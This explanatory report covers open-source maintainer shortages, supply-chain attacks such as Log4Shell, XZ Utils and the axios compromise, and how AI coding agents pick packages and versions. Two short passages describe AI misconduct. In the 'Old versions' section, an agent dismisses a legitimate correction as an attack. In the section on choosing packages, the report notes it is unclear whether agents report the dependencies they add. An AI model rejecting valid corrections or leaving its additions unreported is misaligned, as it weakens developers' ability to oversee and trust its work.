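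In a January 2026 statement, *Ingress NGINX* (2026), Kubernetes' steering and security committees cited research by Datadog, which sells monitoring software, that about half of "cloud native" environments (roughly, systems built to run on platforms like Kubernetes) relied on Ingress NGINX. Datadog presumably measured this among its own customers, so the share among companies in general could be different. The physics laboratory CERN reported a similar figure, about 60% of its deployments at the end of 2025, in *Ingress NGINX retirement experience from end users* (2026), a collection of accounts published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes.

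For years, one or two people developed Ingress NGINX in their evenings and weekends. It began as an example of how to build an ingress controller and became popular because users could adapt it to almost anything. They could insert their own nginx settings, a feature attackers could also abuse. Tabitha Sable, one of the leaders of Kubernetes' security group, once called it "a never-ending CVE piñata", according to The Stack's *There is no number of maintainers of dedicated engineers*. In March 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over an entire cluster without a password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026).

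The maintainers had announced in 2024 that they would wind the project down and build a replacement called InGate. Hardly anyone offered to help with either, and InGate never became usable. In November 2025, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) announced that releases, including security fixes, would end in March 2026. In the January statement, the committees warned readers, "Half of you will be affected," and added that by that point more staff would not have saved the project, because its basic design made the security problems worse.

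Leaving Ingress NGINX took a lot of work. Kubernetes recommended a newer system called Gateway API, but neither it nor any other controller was a direct replacement. Companies had written settings that worked only in Ingress NGINX, such as limits on the size of uploads, and they had to translate and test them. CERN could do this easily for its own services, but many other settings came from software that other people maintained. For those, CERN had to wait for the maintainers to support the new system or contribute the change itself.

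Users had about four months' notice. Cabouly expected the switch to take about nine months, because medical regulations require a slow process for every change. He had learned of the retirement only about a month before the deadline. Other specialists told TechTarget that such cases were fairly rare and that many companies had moved well in advance. Cabouly also asked why the big cloud companies, which sold services built on Ingress NGINX, had not helped to maintain it. Chris Aniszczyk, the foundation's chief technology officer, replied that the foundation doesn't manage its projects directly but publishes data on their health. CERN concluded that a company needs to check the parts of a well-known project separately, because Ingress NGINX was part of Kubernetes' GitHub account but was much less well supported than Kubernetes itself.

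On 13 March 2026, the maintainer James Strong published the last versions of Ingress NGINX, which fixed one more flaw. In *Ingress-nginx final releases*, Strong (2026) explained that Kubernetes would still give catalogue numbers to newly found flaws in the code, but would not fix them or respond to flaws in the components Ingress NGINX contains.

At first little seemed to happen. Varun Raj, who runs cloud platforms at a consulting firm, told TechTarget that systems kept running and that some teams were putting off the move because nothing forced them to act. Companies that stayed could use a fork that Chainguard had started in December, which receives security fixes but no new features. Rancher offers versions patched after March only to commercial customers, according to its *Guide to Ingress NGINX Retirement*. Traefik's *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) argues that a fork can't fix a faulty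 design. Traefik sells a competing controller, but the Kubernetes committees had made much the same point about the design.

On 7 November, *Ingress-NGINX Is Retired* (Allewijn, 2026) was still advising companies on how to move off Ingress-NGINX, starting with a list of where they used it. Eleven days later, the company behind nginx released fixes for ten flaws in the web server. The most serious let an attacker run code on servers that have enabled HTTP/2, a newer way for browsers to fetch pages. *NGINX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one flaw had been in the code since 2015 and that a working attack was on GitHub the day the fixes came out.

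Companies that ran nginx by itself could install the new version, but Ingress NGINX contains its own copy, and nobody at Kubernetes was going to publish an update, as Strong had warned. In *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes* (Jørgenrud, 2026), the consultant Martin Ehrnst advised everyone still using Ingress NGINX to turn off HTTP/2 immediately. He feared that many companies had put off moving away from it until the last minute, and thought far more were affected than anyone knew.

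AI seems to have had no part in the decision to retire Ingress NGINX. The shortage of maintainers went back years, the plan to wind the project down was older than the term "vibe coding", and neither Kubernetes statement mentions AI. The project had users who knew about it but lacked people willing to do the work. AI did matter afterwards. Cornelißen, citing The Register, writes that five teams found the November flaws independently and that most of them had used AI. A company that stayed on the retired version had probably counted on nobody finding such a flaw before it migrated.

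### Whether more maintainers are leaving

Nobody has shown that maintainers have quit more often since AI coding spread, though reports of maintainers under pressure are easy to find. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of AI's effects on open source up to March 2026, lists projects that stopped paying for bug reports or closed themselves to outsiders. These changes suggest strain, but they don't show that maintainers left.

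Published counts of abandoned packages can't be combined into a trend because each defines abandonment differently. The crudest count comes from *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019), which treats any package with no release in 12 months as abandoned but acknowledges that this exaggerates the problem. Miller and colleagues also cite a 2023 report by the security company Sonatype, though it is unclear how Sonatype collected its data.

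| Count | Packages | What counted as unmaintained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* | 801,000 on npm | No release in 12 months | 62% |
| Sonatype | About 130,000 maintained the year before | No longer met Sonatype's standard | 18.6% in one year |
| Miller and colleagues | 28,100 widely used on npm | A notice, or two silent years | 15% in six years |
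| *Weekend at Bernies* | 5,874 repositories behind critical packages | Archived, or a year of unanswered requests | 12.1% in May 2026 |

Sonatype's yearly rate is nearly eight times that of Miller and colleagues. Differences this large would hide a real increase of a fifth or even a half.

A proper test would take a fixed list of packages that companies relied on in, say, January 2022 and apply the same definition of a stopped maintainer to them every year. Departures should rise most among packages whose maintainers depend on website visitors if lost attention is the cause, or among those where AI-made submissions have grown fastest if extra work is the cause. The results would lag, because a maintainer who stopped in March 2026 won't meet a one-year definition until March 2027, or a two-year definition until 2028.

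Some of the people it counted would also come back. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% left for a year or more, with a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Avelino and colleagues found that 18% of the key developers they studied had at some point gone more than a year between commits.

Automated tools can hide a maintainer's departure, since they may keep proposing changes to a project that no one maintains. *Weekend at Bernies* ignores commits by bots for this reason, but an AI agent working through a person's account would be harder to filter out. Conversely, a project that moves from GitHub to another site looks abandoned when it isn't. Maintainers also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes students who graduate and grants that run out.

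The recent near-doubling of new packages on PyPI will also inflate the count of abandoned packages. If one new package in ten loses its maintainer within two years, 12,500 new packages lead to 1,250 departures and 25,000 lead to 2,500, even though maintainers are no more likely to quit. Most of those packages would have almost no corporate users, so a doubling of abandoned packages would be a poor measure of the risk to companies.

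Archived repositories could give an earlier answer, because GitHub shows when an owner archived each one. Sorting the 322 archived repositories in *Weekend at Bernies* by year would be a start, but would miss the larger group of maintainers who left without announcing it.

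## How weak maintenance leads to security incidents in firms

An abandoned package becomes dangerous to a company when someone exploits a flaw in it or adds malicious code to it. Harm that reaches a company through software it took from others is called a supply-chain incident. If Ana stopped maintaining address-parser, an attacker could exploit a flaw that she would no longer fix, or offer to take over the package and then misuse it. An attacker could also steal her npm account, but that could happen just as easily if she were still maintaining the package.

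### A late fix: Log4Shell

Many Java programs use Log4j to log events such as logins and errors. In July 2013, someone outside the project submitted a feature that let Log4j fetch information from other servers. Log4j's volunteer maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, accepted the code without realizing that logged text could trigger a fetch. Programs log much of what strangers type, including usernames and searches, so for more than eight years an outsider could make a program run hostile code by typing the right text.

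The flaw, known as Log4Shell, scored 10 out of 10 for severity. The dates below come from *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba reports the flaw privately |
| 29 November | The team begins reviewing a fix, in public |
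| 6 December | The team posts a test version that contains the fix |
| 9 December | News of the flaw spreads, and attempts to exploit it follow |
| 10 December | The team releases the fixed version |
| 14 to 28 December | The team releases three more updates for further flaws |

Log4j's volunteer maintainers took 16 days to release a fix, a day after the flaw became public. They develop the software in the open, so anyone could see the test version of the fix. The US Cyber Safety Review Board thought a Chinese security company might have worked out the flaw from that version, but couldn't confirm this.

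Companies' work began when the Log4j fix was released. Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, and thousands of other packages contained it, so programmers had to search their own systems and then wait for their software vendors to do the same. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for the flaw less than two hours after it became public. A company that wanted every fix had to update four times in 18 days.

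Log4j was short of maintainers. None of its developers had a job that paid them directly to work on it, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Log4j Support*. In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, the team recalled that only two people had the time and knowledge to publish a release. iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* reports that the maintainers had three sponsors before the crisis, and that one maintainer had 58 soon afterwards.

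People who know the project disagree about whether money would have prevented the flaw. The board concluded that a security expert reviewing the new feature in 2013 could have spotted it, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Sicker says in *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker* that sponsored audits might have found it much sooner, though he has an interest in saying so because the page asks for sponsors. Christian Grobmeier, another maintainer, said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that a better-funded team would not necessarily have caught it. He later said in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* that a team with security training might have, but that interview promotes GitHub's own training fund.

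These views can be reconciled. Paying the same volunteers to do more of the same work would probably have left the flaw in place, while paying an outside expert to look for flaws had a fair chance of finding it. When Grobmeier had money to offer the team, many declined because of taxes or because they already had jobs. But a German public fund later paid three maintainers, and Shiah writes in *Securing the Fundamentals* that two of them were leaving full-time positions to do the work.

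Finding the flaw earlier would not have spared companies the updates, as the board points out, because the flawed versions were already in wide use. Companies were also much slower to update than the volunteers were to fix the flaw. Sonatype, which sells tools for checking packages, found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were still of vulnerable versions, according to SC Media. In Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025), the share was down to 13%, or about 40 million downloads in a year. Automated systems may account for many of these downloads, so the number of vulnerable programs is unknown. Contrast Security, another vendor, examined Java applications instead of downloads and found vulnerable versions in 12% of them in late 2024, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*

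Sonatype also found that, across downloads of all components with known flaws, about 95% had a safer version available and only around 0.5% had no fix. If that is right, companies' exposure to known flaws comes mostly from their failure to update and very little from missing maintainers. However, Sonatype can only count flaws that someone has found, so address-parser counts as safe if nobody has looked for flaws in it since Ana left.

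Log4j 1, the first generation of Log4j, is a better example of abandonment. The team stopped supporting it in 2015. When researchers found a flaw in it in December 2021, the remedy was to move to Log4j 2, which can mean changing a program's code. According to ITPro, 32% of applications relied on Log4j 1. Grobmeier told The Record that it was disappointing to see how many people still used it.

### A tired maintainer and a helpful stranger

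The JavaScript package event-stream had over 1.5 million downloads a week in 2018, and more than 1,600 other packages depended on it, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had written it for fun, no longer used it and had lost interest. When a stranger offered to help, Tarr handed over the right to publish new versions.

On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer added a small dependency to event-stream. A later version of that dependency carried code aimed at the maker of a bitcoin wallet called Copay. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code did nothing on most computers. When Copay's developers built their app, the code inserted itself into the app, then looked for customers who held more than 100 bitcoin and sent their keys to the thief. The company first said it had released no affected versions,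 then found it had. Nobody noticed the malicious code for almost two months, until an outdated function in it caused a warning in another program.

Tarr defended the decision in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), arguing that sharing publishing rights was common practice and that a maintainer who no longer enjoys maintaining a popular package gets "literally nothing" from it. Tarr suggested that companies either pay maintainers or help with the maintenance.

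Either remedy might have worked. A small payment could have kept Tarr interested enough to check what the newcomer published, and a Copay programmer could have taken over the package. But Copay's customers would also have been safe if Tarr had abandoned the package. An abandoned package gets neither fixes nor malicious updates, so handing it to an unknown volunteer can be worse than leaving it alone.

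Whoever took over XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools, was far more patient. Lasse Collin created its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and many Linux programs came to depend on it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent a harmless first improvement in October 2021 and then kept contributing useful work.

The following spring, two other people, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, began to complain on the project's mailing list. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ Utils was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else, which suggests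 that the attacker invented these people.

The pressure worked. By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a new version for the first time. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some versions of Linux, it let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in, through OpenSSH, the software administrators use to control servers remotely. Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu had modified OpenSSH to load another component, which loaded XZ's code, so OpenSSH depended on XZ Utils even though its developers had never chosen that.

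The programmer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024, about five weeks after its release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but companies mostly run stable versions, so they narrowly avoided a disaster. Another programmer had meanwhile proposed removing unneeded dependencies from Linux, which would apparently have cut off the backdoor's route to OpenSSH by accident. This proposal may have made the attacker hurry.

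Collin needed help, and the attacker exploited that. A second trusted maintainer would have made the complaints less persuasive and could have read Jia Tan's changes. Money alone might have helped less, since it would not have cured Collin's illness or given him a colleague. The attack also shows that having more maintainers doesn't always make a project safer. XZ Utils had one exhausted volunteer in 2022 and two active maintainers a year later, but one of the two was the attacker.

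Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), reports that he released clean versions two months after the discovery and opened a donation account in January 2025. He still hadn't finished the article he had promised about what others could learn.

Neither attack needed AI, but an agent could make the same approach easier. It can write useful patches for dozens of projects at once while its owner waits for one tired maintainer to accept help. Projects that now turn away contributions from strangers, such as tldraw, are harder to infiltrate this way.

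### Stolen accounts

Stealing a maintainer's account is quicker than earning trust. The attacker publishes a malicious version under the maintainer's name, and companies' computers download it automatically because it looks like an ordinary update. The code then typically copies the passwords and access keys on those computers, which the attacker can use to get into the companies' systems.

On 8 September 2025, attackers used a fake message to get into the account of a maintainer whose packages together had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Later that month, a worm (malicious code that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud started from one stolen account, used the credentials it found to publish infected versions of other people's packages, and reached more than 500 packages (VentureBeat, 2026). GitHub, which runs the npm package registry, then overhauled how maintainers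 log in.

The best-documented case of 2026 is axios, which programs use to exchange data over the internet. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* (2026) puts axios downloads at roughly 100 million a week. According to a post-mortem by its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, quoted by Openwall (2026), someone posing as the founder of a real company approached him about two weeks before the attack. He was then invited to a convincing copy of the company's chat workspace, with channels where staff seemed to be sharing LinkedIn posts (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers, whom security researchers link to North Korea, eventually got malware onto Saayman's computer and used his npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios on 31 March.

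Saayman had already switched on two-factor authentication. According to Datadog Security Labs, another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, noticed that someone was deleting reports of the attack, warned users and contacted npm. npm removed the bad versions within about three hours of their release. Saayman responded publicly about an hour later.

Having a second maintainer helped end this attack quickly. If Ana's account were stolen while she was asleep, perhaps nobody else would notice until morning. But a shortage of maintainers didn't cause the attack, and better pay would hardly have made Saayman immune to such an elaborate deception.

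But extra people don't help in every way, because each person who can publish is also someone to deceive. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. With one publisher, the package has a 1% risk. With five, the risk is

*1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%*

A project is therefore safest when several people can spot and report a bad version but only a few can publish releases. npm could also require more than one person to approve each release, so that a single stolen account would not be enough to publish a bad version.

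Large companies have lost control of accounts as well. On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of at least 32 packages belonging to Red Hat, one of the largest open-source companies, after taking over an employee's GitHub account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. Red Hat has paid developers and a security team, so a lone volunteer's exhaustion does not explain this attack.

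Other attacks soon followed. RH-ISAC's *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised Through Maintainer Phishing Attack* (2026) describes how, later in June, attackers deceived one maintainer and gained access to a whole family of packages for building AI agents. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified a coordinated compromise of packages from AsyncAPI, a widely used project for describing how programs exchange messages.

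In August, attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a small data-storage package with about 127 million downloads a week. According to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), they used the project's own automated release process, so the malicious versions came with valid provenance, a record of where and how a version was made. The malicious axios versions lacked this record, and VentureBeat pointed out that any tool checking for it would have caught them. A company that started checking provenance after the axios attack would have had no warning from that check in August.

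Early counts of the packages infected by ChainDrop, the worm that spread from keyv, were unreliable. On 5 August, Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reported more than 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 the same day. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that in November attackers again abused a project's release process, this time at Ethersphere, to steal the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

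Neglect may have let in the attacker who published malicious versions of the package node-ipc on 14 May. *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (Vermeer, 2026) suggests that the attacker may have registered the expired internet domain behind a maintainer's email address. The new owner of a domain can receive the old owner's mail, including password reset messages. People who have moved on from a package are more likely to let an old domain lapse and less likely to notice a strange new version. This is a worry for the dead and dormant packages in *Weekend at Bernies* that have a single publishing account. In 2025, PyPI added protection against the use of expired domains to take over accounts, according to *OSS Is Going Just Great*.

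### Whether more attacks mean weaker maintenance

Most of the thieves in this series of attacks targeted maintainers who were still working. A thief wants a package that many companies update automatically, and such packages tend to have active maintainers. The attacks therefore don't prove Koren and colleagues' argument, which is about maintainers who lose their reward and stop.

Attackers are also putting in more effort. *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Amazon attributes four npm attacks to one North Korean group. A government that pays people to spend two weeks deceiving one maintainer will cause more incidents even if every package is well maintained. The increase in malicious packages also began before AI agents were common. *OSS Is Going Just Great* lists a 2024 Sonatype report of more than 704,000 malicious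 packages, up 156% in a year. Attackers can publish such packages under their own names, so that total mostly reflects how active attackers are, and we can learn little about maintainers from it.

To support the economists' view, a study would have to compare otherwise similar packages with and without active maintainers. If attackers succeeded more often against neglected packages, or if their malicious versions of those packages stayed available longer, a growing number of neglected packages would lead to more incidents. The node-ipc attack makes this link plausible, but it is a single case, and even Vermeer is unsure how the attacker got in.

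### How AI makes an old flaw more dangerous

When maintainers publish a fix, attackers can compare the new code with the old and work out how to exploit versions without the fix. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites a case from 2022 in which attackers did this to products from VMware, a software company, within 48 hours. Companies have to install the fix before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

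AI can shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw because models are good at reading code and explaining what a change does. It could save little time on a flaw as simple as Log4Shell, for which scanning began within two hours in 2021. AI probably matters more for flaws that used to take a skilled person weeks to exploit. The nginx attack that appeared in November 2026, on the same day as the fixes, may be an example. But it isn't clear that AI wrote it, and a single case can't show how much the usual time between fix and attack has shrunk.

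AI is also finding flaws that people had overlooked. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, including the document processor Ghostscript and the small image library CGIF. News reports a month earlier described a flaw that an AI system had found in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites in Java. Hackread's *Patch Now* cites Sonatype research showing that 98% of Struts downloads were of versions its developers no longer support. Struts still has maintainers, but companies using those versions are in much the same position as users of an abandoned package.

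Suppose researchers publish a flaw in address-parser. If Ana still maintains the package, she releases a fix the same day and the delivery company installs it 30 days later. If she has left, the company needs a year to replace the package. The table shows how long the company is exposed if attackers need 60 days to build an attack and if they need five.

| | Attack ready after 60 days | Attack ready after 5 days |
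|---|---|---|
| Ana fixes the flaw | 0 days exposed | 25 days exposed |
| Ana has left | 305 days exposed | 360 days exposed |

Faster attacks hurt the company in both cases. With an active maintainer, it can make up for them by installing fixes within five days, but if Ana has left, there is no fix to install. For an abandoned package, the bigger change is that someone finds the flaw at all. Ten years ago, perhaps nobody would have searched through forty lines of address-handling code, and the company would have avoided its 360 days of exposure.

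AI scanning makes a maintained package safer when whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and the maintainers fix it, as happened with cURL's worst flaw of the year. A researcher who wrote to Ana would get no answer. The researcher would then have to either say nothing, leaving companies unaware of the flaw, or publish a warning without a fix, which would alert companies but also tell attackers where to look.

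### What incidents cost companies

The most solid cost figure comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which reports that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell, roughly a year's work for 16 people. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to $3.3 million. A cabinet department is far larger than most companies, so the figure gives a sense of scale but is not an estimate of a typical company's cost.

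The department spent those hours protecting its own networks, with no suggestion that anyone had broken in. Many organizations told the board that the work had delayed other projects, including fixes for other flaws. The board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure and found that criminals had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted. But it said that many victims keep no records and that reporting is largely voluntary. One security company told the board that it had investigated several ransomware attacks that used the flaw in early 2022. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

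Security vendors offer many more numbers, but few measure losses. ITPro reports that Contrast Security's data show more than two successful attempts a month to exploit Log4j in each unprotected application. Contrast sells that protection, and its figure doesn't cover what the attackers did next or what it cost.

Download counts can mislead even more. The packages compromised in September 2025 normally had 2.6 billion downloads a week, but the malicious versions had far fewer. Axios's 100 million downloads a week equal about 1.8 million in three hours, but that many downloads would have been malicious only if every computer took the newest version, and many companies stay on a fixed version. The number of companies affected would be lower still, since one company's systems may download axios hundreds of times a day.

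How much work a company faces after installing a bad version depends mostly on what was on the computer. After the node-ipc attack, Vermeer advised treating any exposed passwords and keys as stolen. The delivery company might have to replace three keys on a test machine in an afternoon, or hundreds across its payment, customer and warehouse systems while checking whether an attacker had already used them.

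The share of these costs caused by a shortage of maintainers is even harder to estimate. A well-funded Log4j team might have avoided the flaw in 2013, which would have saved the US department all 33,000 hours. If the team had only found the flaw in, say, 2019, the department would still have had to search and update its systems, though perhaps less urgently, over a few weeks.

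## How a firm can find its exposed packages when AI agents choose them

A company has to know that its software contains address-parser before it can ask whether Ana still maintains it. Koren and colleagues point out that when an AI agent assembles a program, the developer "may not know which upstream components were used". This was already true of indirect dependencies, which nobody at the delivery company chose, and with an agent it can become true of data-fetcher and map-drawer as well.

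An agent adds a package by writing its name into a manifest, the file that lists a program's direct dependencies, or by running an install command that does the same. This leaves a record that anyone can check later. It is less clear how often agents tell the user what they added. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that will measure this, but it has no results yet.

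### What agents choose

A language model learns about packages from its training data, where popular ones appear far more often. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), every model tested used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other Python libraries. All three are long-established tools for handling data or drawing charts. Several models used NumPy or pandas even for spreading work across many computers, which neither is meant to do. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that AI assistants also write working code more often with mainstream languages and frameworks, which gives programmers another reason to stay with them.

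Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested Anthropic's coding agent in four small new projects, using requests such as "add user authentication" that never named a tool. The agent picked GitHub Actions 94% of the time for running tests automatically and Stripe 91% of the time for payments. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether these favourites are the best tools or just the most common ones in the training data.

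In 12% of its picks, the agent wrote the feature itself instead of using an outside tool. A later edition, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, put the share at 21.4% for the newer model Fable 5. For caching (storing recent results for reuse), Fable 5 wrote its own code 57% of the time, while an older model never did. Amplifying sells such tests to toolmakers, so it gains if they worry that agents will pass them over. Still, a few dozen lines are often enough in a small project, and address-parser is the kind of package an agent could replace this way. The company would then no longer risk losing that package's maintainer, but it would have to maintain forty more lines of its own code.

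In established projects, agents may add few packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents and found that only 1.3% added a dependency. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, far more variety than earlier tests of models suggested. But *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection of pull requests, and its figures imply about 24,000 added dependencies, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more kinds of package, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Because the published figures differ so much, a company that wants to know how often its own agents add packages will need to count them itself.

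Preferring popular packages protects a firm less than it seems to, since about half of the most downloaded npm packages have one maintainer. It also leads more companies to use the same packages, so one maintainer's departure affects more companies.

### Old versions

An agent also has to choose a version, and an older one may lack security fixes. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, and checked whether they asked for the latest version of the package each task called for. In the runs that used that package, the agent asked for an older version 29% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% of the time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

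Most of these mistakes happened when the agent relied on memory. For npm and PyPI packages, the agents mostly used install commands that look up the latest version, and none of those runs installed an outdated version. GitHub Actions has no such command. Both agents wrote its version numbers from memory, and the numbers were out of date every time, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the shares fall to 10% and 22%.

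The researchers' tool, YUL, checks each package version against the registry and rejects old ones. It corrected more than 90% of the runs that used out-of-date versions, with either agent. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as an attack because the release it named was newer than anything in the model's training data.

The newest version isn't always the safest. During the few hours when the malicious versions of axios were on npm, a tool that requires the latest release could have required one of them. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have avoided that attack, but it also delays fixes.

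An old version does the most harm when attackers already know about a flaw in it. Singla and colleagues found that agents chose a version with a publicly known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available in 87% of the agents' cases, but 37% of those cases required a major upgrade, compared with 13% for people. Major upgrades are the most likely to break other code. The comparison is rough because the agents and the people may have been doing different work.

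### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes name a package that has never existed. If the delivery company's agent tries to install one from npm, the installation normally fails. But if an attacker has noticed that models invent that name and has registered it first, the agent installs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this attack.

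The best-known figures are from a 2025 paper by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and got rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The rate for the one open model in the test was no longer much higher than the rates for the commercial models. The best model of 2024 had already achieved 3.6%, so the top models had hardly improved. Churilov's earlier drafts gave higher rates, partly because they counted some real packages as invented when the name used in code differed from the name in the registry.

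Churilov's models answered without looking anything up. An agent that installs the package and runs the code will usually discover at once that a name doesn't exist, so an invented name should rarely reach a finished program unless an attacker has already registered it. That seems uncommon, since the five models invented 2,282 names and within about six months somebody had registered 25 of them, at least one with malware. But all five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could attack users of several companies' AI.

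*Names Can Hurt* (2026) covers small models that programmers run on their own computers. Half of the package names these models made up already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. This doesn't contradict Churilov, who counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model wrote it. A firm therefore has to check who is behind a package as well as whether it exists.

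### Making the list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of all the components in a piece of software, with their versions. The law is starting to require some firms to produce one, but any company that wants to find its weak points needs one.

Tools can produce most of an SBOM automatically. The parcel-tracking page's manifest lists only data-fetcher and map-drawer, perhaps with a range of acceptable versions. The lock file records exactly what the computer installed, including indirect dependencies such as redirect-handler and address-parser. An SBOM based on the manifest alone would leave out these indirect dependencies, which make up most of the components.

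Even the lock file doesn't show code that programmers have pasted in, which Black Duck's auditors had to search for separately. An agent that reproduces part of a package from memory would create the same problem. The company should also make a new SBOM for every release and compare it with the last one to see what its agents have added.

The next step is to mark the components in products the company can't do without. For the delivery company, those products might include parcel tracking and payments but not the program that books meeting rooms. If address-parser is in both the tracking page and the meeting-room program, the company marks it.

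### Checking who looks after each package

Julian Gericke of LSD Open told TechCentral that vibe-coded open-source projects will probably flood the market, and that companies will struggle to tell which ones are well written, well maintained and backed by a good team. The number of new packages on PyPI has nearly doubled, which fits his first prediction. The second is plausible too, because an agent can now quickly write the thorough documentation that used to show that somebody cared about a project. But if agents keep choosing established packages, many of the new projects may never reach companies.

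Gericke also expects companies to invest in mature projects because they will need them more. That investment would benefit LSD Open, which sells services for such projects. Companies had good reasons to support Log4j too, but its maintainers had hardly any sponsors before the crisis.

For each marked package, the company needs answers to four questions. Here they are for address-parser, while Ana is still maintaining it:

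| Question | Where to look | Address-parser |
|---|---|---|
| How many people maintain it now? | The past year's commits and replies, and the accounts that can publish | One |
| When was the last release? | The registry | 14 months ago |
| Does anyone respond to security reports? | Past security warnings, and how long the fixes took | No reports so far |
| Who pays for the work? | Sponsors and the maintainers' employers | Nobody, as far as anyone can tell |

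The count of maintainers should include only people who have worked on the package recently. Funding is often the hardest thing to find out. Many projects publish a security policy that explains how to report a flaw, but this doesn't prove anyone reads the reports.

Checking 1,100 components at 20 minutes each would take one person about nine weeks. Companies therefore tend to use automated scores for the first pass and have people look only at the packages that matter most.

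### What the scores measure

The best-known score comes from OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool introduced in 2020 by the Open Source Security Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. It runs 18 checks on a project's code repository and scores each from 0 to 10. One check looks for a security policy, and another for known but unfixed flaws. The overall score is a weighted average, with more weight on checks for more serious risks.

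The check called "Maintained" matters most here. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, give its formula, which counts commits and the maintainers' activity on issues over the past 90 days:

*score = 10 × (commits + issue activity) ÷ (90 ÷ 7)*

Scorecard rounds the result and caps it at 10, so an average of one action a week earns full marks. If Ana made five commits and answered bug reports on three days, the result would be 10 × 8 ÷ 12.86 ≈ 6.2, and address-parser would score 6. An archived project scores 0.

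A company should look at the maintenance check separately, because the overall score can hide a low result. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) used 15 of the checks. With its weights, a package that scored 0 for maintenance and 10 for everything else would still get 9.2 overall.

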